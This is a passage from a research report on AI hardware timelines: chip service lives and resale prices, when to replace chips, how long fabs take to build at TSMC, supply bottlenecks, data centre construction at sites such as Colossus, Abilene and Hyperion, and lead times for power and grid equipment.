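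Resale prices are less favourable to the operators. Cao and colleagues found that a V100 with a launch price of $10,000 sold for about $60 in March 2026, and that a $12,000 A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory sold for $1,900. By then Nvidia had dropped the V100 from the newest version of its programming software, and Microsoft's cloud had stopped offering it. The A100 has kept its value better. Cao and colleagues paid $215 each for V100s in May 2024, or 2% of the launch price, when the design was six years old. At almost the same age, the A100 still fetched 16%. (The V100 figure is a bulk price, which exaggerates the difference.)

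Used A100s nevertheless look cheap for chips with years of profit ahead of them. The 80-gigabyte version sold for about $5,800 in March 2026, which is roughly one year's rental income after running costs on Zeoli's figures. Buyers may expect rents to drop sharply, and they also have to supply a server, a site and customers before a bare chip earns anything. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. National Law Review reported in December 2025 that H100 systems resold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. In March 2026, Cao and colleagues valued a used H100 at $18,500, or 58% of its 2024 list price.

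How well an old chip suits lighter work depends on how light the work is. Cao and colleagues tested their V100s on two versions of Meta's Llama model, one with 8 billion parameters (a model's learned numbers) and one with 70 billion. They measured the cost per million tokens, the word fragments models read and write, at American electricity prices. On the small model, hardware and electricity together cost $0.0016 for V100s over a five-year life, against $0.0046 for an H100. On the large model, the V100s cost $0.24 and H100s only $0.05. Electricity alone accounted for $0.20 of the V100s' cost, so they would be more expensive than H100s for the large model even if the chips were free.

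The evidence suggests that recent chips stay in service for closer to six years than three. The main cloud providers have kept offering chip models for seven to nine years after launch, though they installed many of the individual chips later, so those chips served for less time. Cao and colleagues say that data centres typically retire chips after about three years, in line with warranties, but they give no fleet records to support this.

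### Replacing a working chip when power is scarce

So far the choice has been between running an old chip and switching it off. In a data centre with no spare power, keeping the old chip also means going without a new one. Let v be a chip's yearly value per watt after running costs, and k the yearly capital cost per watt of a new chip. The owner gains by replacing the old chip when

v(new) − k(new) > v(old)

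The old chip's purchase price doesn't appear, because the owner can't get it back. Any resale value would make replacement slightly more attractive.

The table uses the speeds that Cao and colleagues measured on the 70-billion-parameter model to estimate roughly how much each chip earns per watt. An H100 rented at $2.35 an hour for 70% of the year brings in about $14,400, or $21 for each of its 700 watts. The table assumes that the other chips earn the same amount for the same work. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts and costs $75,000 as part of a complete system, or about $20 per watt a year when spread over five years at an assumed 10% interest. Electricity, cooling and space cost roughly the same per watt for every chip, so leaving them out does not change the comparison.

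| Chip | Work per watt (H100 = 1) | Yearly value per watt | Value less new capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (new) | 1.30 | $27 | $7 |
| H100 (installed) | 1.00 | $21 | $21 |
| A100 (installed) | 0.76 | $16 | $16 |
| V100 (installed) | 0.01 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

On these figures, an owner short of power should replace V100s with B200s but keep A100s and H100s. This fits what cloud companies have done, although the V100's loss of software support would also explain why they retired it. On the small model too, a V100's work is worth less per watt, at about $3, than a B200's, at about $11 after capital costs.

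The result for the H100 could easily change. At current rents, replacement pays once a new chip does about twice as much work per watt as an H100. Kshirsagar cites a claim that chips of the B200's generation run models four to five times as fast as an H100. If a B200 ran four times as fast on 1,000 watts, it would do 2.8 times the work per watt, and replacing the H100 immediately would pay. Higher rents also favour replacement, because the new chip has more work to sell from each watt. With the B200's measured advantage of 30%, the H100's rent would have to reach about $7.40 an hour, close to its 2023 peak, before replacement paid. A shortage of chips discourages replacement by raising k.

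Brightman believes that limited power already forces large companies to replace equipment quickly, and that only about a third of their spending expands capacity. But their balance sheets suggest that they still have most of their old equipment. The original cost of Amazon's servers and networking equipment rose from $113 billion to $172 billion during 2025 (Amazon 2026), and Meta's equivalent total rose from $68 billion to $98 billion. Mass retirement would have held these totals down. Amazon also added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027, so many new chips can go into new space instead of replacing old ones.

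### Why the installed stock is young

Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If it kept growing at the latest year's slower rate of 2.6-fold, it would rise from roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 40 million at the end of 2026.

Such growth keeps the stock young, as the turnover formula implies. To see how little service life changes this, suppose the stock grows at a continuous rate g and every chip leaves after L years. The share that is less than a years old is then

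(1 − e^(−ga)) / (1 − e^(−gL))

The table gives the share less than two years old.

| Growth of the stock | Chips retired after 3 years | Chips retired after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% |
| 50% a year | 79% | 61% |
| 2.6-fold a year | 90% | 85% |

Doubling the service life from three years to six halves the share of recent equipment in a stock of constant size, but lowers it by only five percentage points at 2.6-fold growth. The 50% row is closer to the companies' accounts, in which servers measured at original cost grew by 52% at Amazon and 43% at Meta in 2025. Equipment looks older when measured by cost or watts than when measured by computing power.

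The oldest AI chips now contribute little to the world's supply of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 700,000 A100s in 2022, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s. That was less than 1.5% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, so it makes almost no difference to the total whether owners scrap these chips after four years or eight. AI companies will also have replaced the models running on them several times before the chips are scrapped.

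Service life would matter much more if chip deliveries stopped growing. Owners who kept their chips for six years would eventually have twice as many in use as owners who retired them after three.

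## How long it takes to expand chip production

The average age of installed AI chips stays low only while deliveries keep growing, and deliveries can't grow for long without more factory capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, quoted by the industry site SemiWiki, says a chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC can make a limited number of extra AI chips within months by changing what its existing fabs produce.

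### From decision to full output

A large new fab costs more than $20 billion. The building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of this, according to a Semiconductor Digest report on a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of the construction firm Exyte. Most of the rest pays for about 2,000 tools, the machines that deposit, pattern and etch the layers of a chip. The tools stand in a cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers.

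TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020. Construction began in April 2021, according to a company fact sheet reprinted by SemiWiki, and the first tools arrived in December 2022, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Fortune (2024) quotes Wei as saying that the fab began making engineering wafers, which test the production line, in April 2024. The news site Focus Taiwan reports that commercial production started in the last quarter of that year.

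| Stage at TSMC's first Arizona fab | End of stage | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, from announcement to groundbreaking | April 2021 | 11 months |
| Shell and cleanroom, until the first tools arrived | December 2022 | 20 months |
| Tool installation, until the first test wafers | April 2024 | 16 months |
| Qualification, until commercial production | Late 2024 | 6 to 8 months |

Permits can take longer than any of these stages. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) reports that US environmental reviews of major projects averaged 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, and that air-quality permits took 12 to 18 months for some large facilities. TSMC broke ground after 11 months, so it can't have waited for an average-length review. A fab needs an environmental review of this kind only if it counts as a major federal action, and a government subsidy might make it one.

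Chipmakers order tools while the fab is still under construction. Epoch AI estimates that the main equipment arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. Much of it comes from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers with light. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Each tool also needs dozens of connections for power, gases and chemicals, and crews have to make more than 50,000 of these connections in a large fab.

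During qualification, the fab and its customers check that chips from the new line work reliably. During the ramp, the final one to two years of Wei's timeline, engineers raise the number of wafers and the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Output therefore lags well behind spending. TSMC budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for capital spending in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025, but Wei expected this to add little to output that year and only marginally more in 2027, TrendForce reports.

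A new generation of chip technology takes longer still. TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop its next process, build the capacity and reach high volume, Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Customers need two to three of those years to learn to design a complex chip for a new process, according to Tom's Hardware. A fab that copies an existing process avoids most of this work.

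### Taiwan, Arizona and Japan

VerWey finds that the roughly 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 began production an average of 682 days after construction started. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. The average was 642 days in Taiwan in the 2010s and 584 in Japan over the whole period. These figures exclude time spent on permits and other work before construction.

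American fabs of the 2010s therefore took about 40% longer to build than Taiwanese ones. Recent accounts describe a wider gap. Blaschitz gives 38 months for the United States and about 20 for a very large fab in Taiwan, while Wei says in the South China Morning Post that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as it would have in Taiwan. Blaschitz's figures may differ partly because the American one includes design and permits, while the Taiwanese one may not.

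The table compares target dates for the start of production at five TSMC fabs. Process generations have names such as 3 nanometres (3nm), and those with smaller numbers are newer.

| Fab | Target | Outcome, or position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | Early 2024, set in 2021 | Late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 2026, set in 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan, new 3nm fab | First half of 2027, set by April 2026 | On schedule |
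| Tainan, additional 3nm fab | First half of 2028, set in October 2026 | Just announced |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second | 2028, after an earlier delay | Still 2028 |

rtenews' *Apple's Chip Partner TSMC to Begin Mass Production of 5nm Chips* (2021) reports TSMC's first production target for its Arizona fab. Fortune (2023) reports that in July 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers. TSMC beat the revised date, but the fab still ended up about nine months behind the original plan.

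The second Arizona fab is a poorer measure of how fast TSMC can build. TSMC (2022) had already started construction when it set the 2026 target. Workers raised the last steel beam in February 2024, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024), but by that April the target had slipped to 2028, as the Arizona Technology Council reports. TSMC later brought it forward. In October 2026 the building was complete and TSMC was installing tools, according to the earnings-call transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. The gap of more than two years between finishing the frame and installing tools suggests that TSMC was in no hurry, and Wei has said that its American schedule depends mostly on the market and customer demand.

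In Taiwan, TSMC announced the additional Tainan fab 15 to 20 months before its planned start of production. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* describes the earlier one, which TSMC had announced by April 2026, at most 15 months before its planned start. Preparation may have begun before either announcement, so the full lead times are probably longer. Both fabs also have two advantages that Arizona lacked, an existing cluster and a process that TSMC already runs in volume.

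In Taiwan's industrial zones, a fab generally needs one permit from a central authority, while in Arizona TSMC needed thousands of approvals, according to a news report quoted in Hot Air's *It's Still Hard to Build Things in the US* (2025). Where local rules for chipmaking did not exist, TSMC helped write them, ending up with 18,000 rules at a cost of $35 million. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* adds that American builders do not work around the clock. Blaschitz puts more weight on experience, saying that Taiwanese crews build fabs so often that their drawings can leave out half the detail a Western crew would need.

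Individual fabs can be delayed even in Japan, where construction is fast on average. TSMC's first Kumamoto fab has been in volume production since late 2024, according to Futu, but TSMC delayed the second because construction had overloaded local roads. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told reporters that a drive that once took 10 to 15 minutes now took almost an hour (Fortune, 2025).

### Three ways to get more AI chips

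The quickest way to make more AI chips is to give them wafer capacity that now serves other products. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI processors and server CPUs, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones brought in 21%. Switching all the smartphone capacity to high-performance chips would raise their output by about 30%, though revenue is only a rough guide to wafers. AI processors alone would gain a larger percentage if they took all of it. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured for AI computing power, a 30% increase equals three to four months of growth, and TSMC could make the switch only once. A leading-edge wafer takes roughly 90 days to process, so with packaging and testing, the first extra chips would arrive after about four months, assuming the AI chip already has a design for that manufacturing process.

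TSMC also converts tools from one process to another, and Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that it is moving some 5nm capacity to 3nm. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, TSMC's revenue from 3nm wafers rose by roughly a quarter while its 5nm revenue stayed almost flat. This is consistent with conversion, although prices and better productivity may also have contributed. Conversion adds fewer AI chips than these figures suggest, because some of the 5nm lines were already making AI chips.

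Epoch AI estimates that adding tools to an existing fab takes about two years, including delivery, installation and the time needed to reach high yields. The added capacity depends on how much cleanroom space is free, so it can be large when a company is still filling recently constructed buildings. TSMC expects its yearly 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027, as several fabs already in production expand their output.

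Building a new fab takes longest but can add the most capacity. TSMC planned its first two Arizona fabs for a combined 600,000 wafers a year, or about 25,000 a month each. Assuming, for illustration, 50 working H100-sized processors per wafer, one such fab could make 15 million a year, nearly the number of H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The real gain would be smaller because no fab uses all its wafers for AI, and recent AI chips combine two or more large processors in each package.

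| Method | Time to extra output | Rough gain |
|---|---|---|
| Move capacity from smartphones | About four months | At most 30% more high-performance chips, once |
| Add tools to existing fabs | About two years | Can more than double a new process's capacity where there is space to fill |
| Build a new fab | Three to five years to full output | About 25,000 wafers a month at Arizona's planned size |

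Epoch AI allows four to five years to build a new leading-edge fab, including time for permits. The Tainan fabs may start production sooner, but will need more time to reach full output.

### Lithography, packaging and memory

A processor is useless without memory and packaging, so output depends on whichever stage has the least capacity.

Lithography limits new fabs more than current production. TSMC said in July 2026 that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans because it reserves tools well in advance. By October, it said the supply of tools was tight. ASML announced in July that for 2028 it would expand production of its extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. A chipmaker that decides in 2026 to build more than it had planned may therefore have to wait for ASML to expand.

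Packaging was already holding back sales. Wei said in July that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed EMIB-T, a rival packaging technology, because extra packaging capacity elsewhere would help TSMC's larger wafer business grow. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC also sends packaging work to outside firms. TSMC's largest packages in production cover five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing packages that cover nine and 14 times that area. If AI chips move to these sizes, each will use more packaging capacity, so the number of packages could grow more slowly than capacity.

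The best evidence of a memory shortage is the price. Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, which means that its customers paid about seven times what the goods cost to make. TSMC's own margin of about 67% implies roughly three times. The comparison exaggerates the difference in scarcity because TSMC, according to Wei, avoids sudden price rises that would hurt its customers. But an 86% margin is hard to explain without a severe shortage.

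Memory was probably the tightest stage in late 2026, with packaging close behind. The three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory need new fabs to make much more of it, whereas TSMC can outsource some packaging. This ranking is uncertain because both pieces of evidence date from July and one is indirect. Processor wafers were also short. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target but made an exception for 3nm, and that in October Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow. Because all three stages were short, expanding only one would add few finished chips.

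### Why old fabs keep running

Fabs stay in use long after newer ones overtake them. TSMC's 7nm process went into volume production in 2018 and still brought in 10% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Older processes accounted for another 21%. TSMC is also adding capacity for some of these older processes, in Japan to make image sensors and in Germany to make chips for cars and industrial equipment.

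Many chips gain little from smaller transistors, so older manufacturing processes remain good enough for them. Under the retirement rule in Whelan's model, a fab is worth running as long as its chips earn more than the cost of its labour, power, materials and upkeep. The building can also outlast many of its tools. VerWey describes an Intel fab in Oregon that made 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes under a single flexible air permit.

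The supply of AI chips therefore grows almost entirely through expansion. Closing a fab that makes car chips would not increase the output of AI processors, because its tools can't print patterns fine enough. In the turnover formula, δ is close to zero, and the newest processes gain share only as fast as companies add capacity for them. TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processes together reached 41% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than three years after 3nm production began. Their share of wafers is smaller, because newer wafers cost more.

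The long service lives of fabs help in an emergency. A country that needed more AI chips quickly could take over leading-edge lines that now make phone chips, and older fabs could keep supplying the rest of the economy.

### What money and better AI could speed up

Rules and organisation explain why construction takes longer in Arizona than in Taiwan. If Blaschitz's figures are comparable, about 18 of the 38 months in the United States have no physical cause. Governments could remove some of this delay. Intel's flexible air permit, for instance, saved it hundreds of business days. More money could pay for night shifts and training, but workers would still need time to gain experience. In 2023, TSMC asked for faster visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers. Two years later, Wei told President Trump that a lack of skilled labour would make it "very, very difficult" to finish TSMC's larger American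 programme within five years.

AI could help with design and planning before it can do any of the physical work. Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a detailed computer model of the fab to find faults before construction. Better AI might also draft permit applications and shorten chip design. Pouring concrete and connecting pipes would still require people or robots on site.

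A company can pay more for an earlier place in ASML's queue, but then another company waits longer. Total deliveries rise only when ASML and its suppliers expand, and building that capacity also takes time.

The wafer cycle is harder to shorten. A chip has many layers, and each must be finished before the next is added. More machines reduce the time a wafer spends waiting between steps, but not the time it spends being processed. If engineers change an early step, they may not see the full effect on yield for about 90 days, which leaves enough time for four full rounds of testing a year. They can learn faster by trying many variants at once and testing parts of the sequence separately.

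Better AI could reduce the number of cycles. Suppose a fab needs six three-month cycles to reach good yields. If AI chose experiments well enough to halve that number, the fab would still need nine months. Ord's analysis of feedback loops depends on this kind of minimum time per cycle. Existing knowledge seems able to shorten the process a great deal. By October 2024, only six months after its first test wafers, TSMC's Arizona fab had higher yields than comparable fabs in Taiwan. But it was using a process that TSMC had already refined in Taiwan, and a fab starting on a new process has no such lessons to copy.

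## How long it takes to build an AI data centre

Chips can't run until they are in a building that can power and cool them. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is faster than building a new chip factory, but times vary widely between sites. xAI opened the first phase of its Colossus data centre in four months, while Meta's Hyperion will probably take about four years.

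### The steps and their order

A developer first acquires land and applies for permits. In the United States these usually cover air quality, water and building work, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Most sites need an air permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. Crews then clear the land, lay foundations and put up the shell, meaning the frame, walls and roof. The electrical plant includes a substation, the backup generators and the cables that feed each hall. The cooling plant is mainly large chillers or cooling towers, which stand beside the building or on its roof. Finally, technicians fit out the halls, install the racks of servers, connect them into a network and test the whole system.

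Some of these steps must happen in order, since racks need a roof over them and can't run without power and cooling. Others overlap, especially on a campus with several buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images to track construction at a campus in Texas. In late September 2025, Building 1 was running, crews were still working on Building 2, Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had a roof. Oracle began delivering racks in June, three months before Building 1 was fully operational.

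When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. This period, about a third of a 15-month project, covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

Epoch AI measures the size of a site by its IT power, the electricity its servers and network can draw. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to that. Building a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works.

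### Measured build times

A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to the research firm Sightline Climate (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates one to two years for a data centre costing about $3 billion and up to three years for a very large one.

For the biggest sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power at 1 to 3.6 years, though some of the end dates were forecasts. Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt between January and July 2026, but at least two were late, by roughly two to four months. It expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt in February 2026, 12 months after construction began, but the later estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* imply that the site got there between early April and mid-June. Abilene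 was due to reach a gigawatt in July 2026, but in September its six working buildings could draw only about 880 megawatts, and Epoch AI did not expect the seventh until November.

Epoch AI has also argued that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. Even so, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Companies can sustain this growth if they start each larger site before the previous one is finished, but they must then commit the money before they know whether the smaller site will pay off.

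The table compares three sites, using Epoch AI's dates.

| | Colossus 1 | Abilene | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction began | April 2024 | May 2024 | December 2024 |
| First phase open | September 2024 | September 2025 | End of 2028 (expected) |
| Time to first phase | 4 months | 16 months | 4 years |
| Full operation | July 2025 | November 2026 (estimated) | End of 2029 (expected) |
| Time to full operation | 15 months | 29 months | 5 years |
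| IT power when full | 340 MW | 824 MW | 2,064 MW |

### Colossus: an old factory and temporary power

In September 2024 Musk announced that 100,000 Nvidia H100s were online in Memphis, Tennessee, and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 131 days, counted from the first work on an access road. According to xAI's website, quoted in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the company had been told to expect the work to take 24 months.

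xAI saved most of this time by moving into a vacant Electrolux factory, so it had no shell to build. The factory's grid connection supplied only 8 megawatts, according to the newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything*, while the first phase needed about 139 megawatts for its servers and network alone. xAI built its own substation in 97 days and brought in gas turbines as a supplement. The regional power authority approved a 150-megawatt supply only in November, two months after the chips came online. Aerial photographs described in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* later showed 35 turbines on the site.

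The 122 days don't include the preparation. The newsletter dates the purchase of the factory to December 2023, about nine months before the first phase opened. Fortune says xAI chose the site only in June 2024, but Epoch AI's images show construction six weeks earlier.

Sources disagree on how long the second phase took. xAI says it doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Epoch AI says the cluster reached that size in February 2025, five and a half months after the first phase. xAI may have counted chips when it installed them, and Epoch AI when they were running. Colossus 1 now holds chips equal to about 276,000 H100s, and in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of them.

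xAI repeated the method at Colossus 2. It started with another existing building, acquired a former power plant just across the state border in Mississippi, and obtained temporary approval to run turbines there. The first 110,000 processors came online less than eight months after land clearing began. SemiAnalysis counts six months, against 15 for a comparable project by Oracle, OpenAI and the infrastructure company Crusoe. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest known AI data centre, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI.

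Other developers can copy this only where they find a large empty building and a quick source of power. OpenAI's Stargate programme has one such site in Lordstown, Ohio, where a Foxconn plant already has a substation. But Lordstown has banned future data centres, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

### Abilene: a campus that opened in stages

Crusoe built the Abilene campus for OpenAI on bare land, so it is a better guide to what a well-funded developer can usually do. The campus has eight buildings of equal capacity.

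| Buildings in operation | Date | Months since land clearing | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 2 | December 2025 | 19 | 25% |
| 4 | May 2026 | 24 | 50% |
| 6 | September 2026 | 27 | 75% |
| 8 | November 2026 (estimated) | 29 | 100% |

Oracle confirmed in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings. It gave no date for the last two, so Epoch AI estimated one from the pace of the earlier buildings.

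The campus opened in stages, so its completion date overstates the delay. The average unit of capacity came into use after about 24 months, almost five months before the last building. By the time that building opens, the others could have done almost five months' worth of the whole campus's computing. A developer that needed only the first building would have waited 16 months. That building's chips were equal to 127,000 H100s, more computing power than the world's leading data centres had in mid-2024.

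### Hyperion: finished buildings waiting for power

At Meta's Hyperion data centre in rural Louisiana, construction is well ahead of the power supply. By September 2026, 21 months after land clearing began, Meta had completed three buildings and was working on at least five more, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. In November the site still had no working AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to open by the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy plans to finish two gas power plants next to the campus. It expects full operation a year later, when a third plant is due. The first three buildings may therefore stand idle for more than two years.

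That opening date is uncertain. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast an opening in January 2028, almost a year earlier. Meta could also open part of the campus sooner if it found temporary power, as xAI did. Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* (2025) reports that Meta already uses on-site generation and tents to speed up its other construction.

Developers install servers last, so a data centre that opens late can use newer chips, which make up for some of the lost computing. Epoch AI projects about twice as much computing per watt at Hyperion in 2028 as at Abilene in 2026.

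The date of full operation also depends on what counts as the full site. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Meta announced a 5-gigawatt campus and raised the budget from $10 billion to $50 billion. Epoch AI's projection for 2029 covers less than half of that power. Plans can also shrink, as when OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene.

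### Fitting new chips into an old building

Servers account for about two thirds of a data centre's cost and wear out or become obsolete first. Recent AI chips seem to stay in service for about six years. As a rule of thumb, chillers, generators and switchgear last 15 to 25 years, and the building shell lasts several decades. An owner could therefore replace the servers two or three times before the cooling plant wore out. Each replacement would cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, compared with $38 billion for a new data centre, and would need no new shell or grid connection.

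New chips fit easily if the site has enough power and cooling for all of them, and if its cables and cooling system can deliver enough to each rack. Newer chips are more likely to exceed the limit per rack than the site's total. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 imply that a rack of 32 H100s draws about 40 kilowatts, while Nvidia's standard rack of 72 B200s, the next generation, draws about 130 kilowatts.

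Suppose a hall has power and cooling for 100 racks of 40 kilowatts each. Its 4 megawatts would be enough for 30 of the new racks, which would provide about 70% more computing power, at the chips' rated speeds, than the 100 old racks and leave most of the floor empty. But each new rack would need more than three times as much power and cooling as an old one, so the owner would have to install pipes for liquid coolant and heavier cables. The owner could avoid some of this work by buying the new chips in smaller servers and spreading them out. Epoch AI expects Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious cooling equipment outside, to become less viable as power density rises.

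xAI has already refitted the cooling at Colossus 1. It added 30,000 B200s in July 2025 without removing older chips, and by February 2026 it had switched entirely from air-cooled chillers to cooling towers. The number of chips stayed the same during the refit, so xAI may have switched to save electricity, since towers generally use less. The site's estimated computing capacity fell by about a quarter for seven weeks during the work and then recovered. The refit took roughly five months, compared with 16 for a new building at Abilene.

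xAI used the chillers at Colossus for less than two years, although it may have moved them to another site. Operators of a fast-changing data centre can therefore remove cooling equipment before the chips it was meant to outlast.

### Delays and cancellations in 2026

Many projects miss their announced dates. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Sightline Climate counted 140 data centres due to open that year, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts, and expected 30% to 50% of them to be late. Sightline also found no sign of construction for up to 11 gigawatts, which suggests a larger shortfall, because very little of that capacity could open before 2027 at typical build times.

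SynMax, a company that sells forecasts based on satellite images, says developers once claimed that nearly 600 projects, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, would open in 2026. It now expects about 200 projects, totalling about 10 gigawatts. *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (Tom's Hardware) reports that SynMax's data suggested about 40% of American sites due in 2026 would be more than three months late, which the companies deny. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to open in the next two years.

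These shortfalls partly reflect how freely developers announce projects. Developers that disclose their progress give a better idea of real delays. Latitude Media reports that the developer QTS has announced almost 5 gigawatts since January 2024, and that about a quarter of it was due by the end of 2025 but was still under construction after that date.

The most common explanations for delays are a lack of power and grid equipment, a shortage of workers, and local opposition. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that data centres are driving up wages for skilled trades and making homes and businesses more expensive to build. A survey of Georgia's construction industry found that competition for workers was affecting other developments (Hansen, 2026, *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms*).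 AI companies can usually outbid housebuilders for electricians, so the shortage may delay other construction more than it delays data centres. Training more electricians takes years, but employers can also recruit people with related skills. The staffing company Kelly Services recommends looking in telecommunications and grid operations (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*).

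Local opposition has grown quickly. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that $130 billion of projects were delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, the research initiative Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that opposition had blocked or delayed, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The firm Relae counts only projects that opposition stopped outright. Its count rose from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 a year later, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

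Relae values the 16 projects at $64 billion. At Epoch AI's cost figures, that would pay for about 1.7 gigawatts of IT power if the valuation includes servers, or more than 5 gigawatts if it covers only land, buildings and utility works. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks total 15.7 gigawatts, so the loss is substantial unless developers find other sites.

Finding sites may become harder, because some governments now restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports a moratorium on new hyperscale sites in New York State and a temporary pause in Cleveland. *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the county, long the centre of the American industry, paused approvals for data centres and substations for 12 months. Such measures have little effect on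 computing capacity at first, because a large project blocked in late 2026 would probably not have opened until 2028.

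## How long it takes to add power and grid capacity

Equipment for generating and carrying electricity lasts for decades, but getting new equipment may take longer than building a data centre. For large transformers and transmission lines, most of that time is spent waiting for a factory slot or official approval. The table gives typical American figures.

| Equipment | Service life | Build time | Lead time for a new buyer |
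|---|---|---|---|
| Gas power plant | 30 to 40 years | About 3.5 years | Four years or more; some turbines alone take seven |
| Large transformer | About 40 years | About three months | Up to four years |
| Long transmission line | 40 years or more | Two to three years | Often ten years or more |
| Solar farm with batteries | 25 years for panels, about 13 for batteries | About two years, including permits | About two years off the grid, 2.5 to five on it |
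| Nuclear reactor | 40 to 80 years | About ten years at the latest American plant | About 15 years at the same plant |

The figures for solar farms and for building gas plants come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). The other service lives are rules of thumb.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, have the widest gap between build time and lead time. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for large ones. Making the transformer takes about 6% of a four-year lead time. Newkirk and colleagues also list backlogs for circuit breakers and for the special steel in transformer cores, so part of the shortage lies further up the supply chain.

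Transmission lines are slow to build mainly because of permits and disputes over routes. Developers proposed SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006. They started construction in 2023 and planned to finish in 2026, so preparation took almost six times as long as the planned construction.

Nuclear plants are slow to build even after approval. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in 2008, began construction in 2013 and opened them in 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies usually build a reactor in five to six years, so some of the American delay is avoidable.

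### How a large customer connects to the grid

A developer that wants grid power first sends the local utility a request with the site, the amount of power and the date, and usually pays a deposit. The utility's engineers then model the grid with the new load to check whether any line or transformer would overload at the busiest hours, including when another line has failed. A second study lists the equipment the connection needs and its cost.

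If the developer accepts, it signs an agreement and puts up money as security. The utility gets permits, orders transformers and circuit breakers, and builds a substation and any new lines. After testing, it switches on the supply, often in stages.

The studies need only months of engineering work but can take years. Engineers assume in each study that the applicants ahead in the queue will go through with their projects, so when an applicant drops out, they may have to redo the studies for those behind it. A transformer ordered only after the agreement can then add several years. Delays are longest when the studies show that the region needs a new transmission line or power plant.

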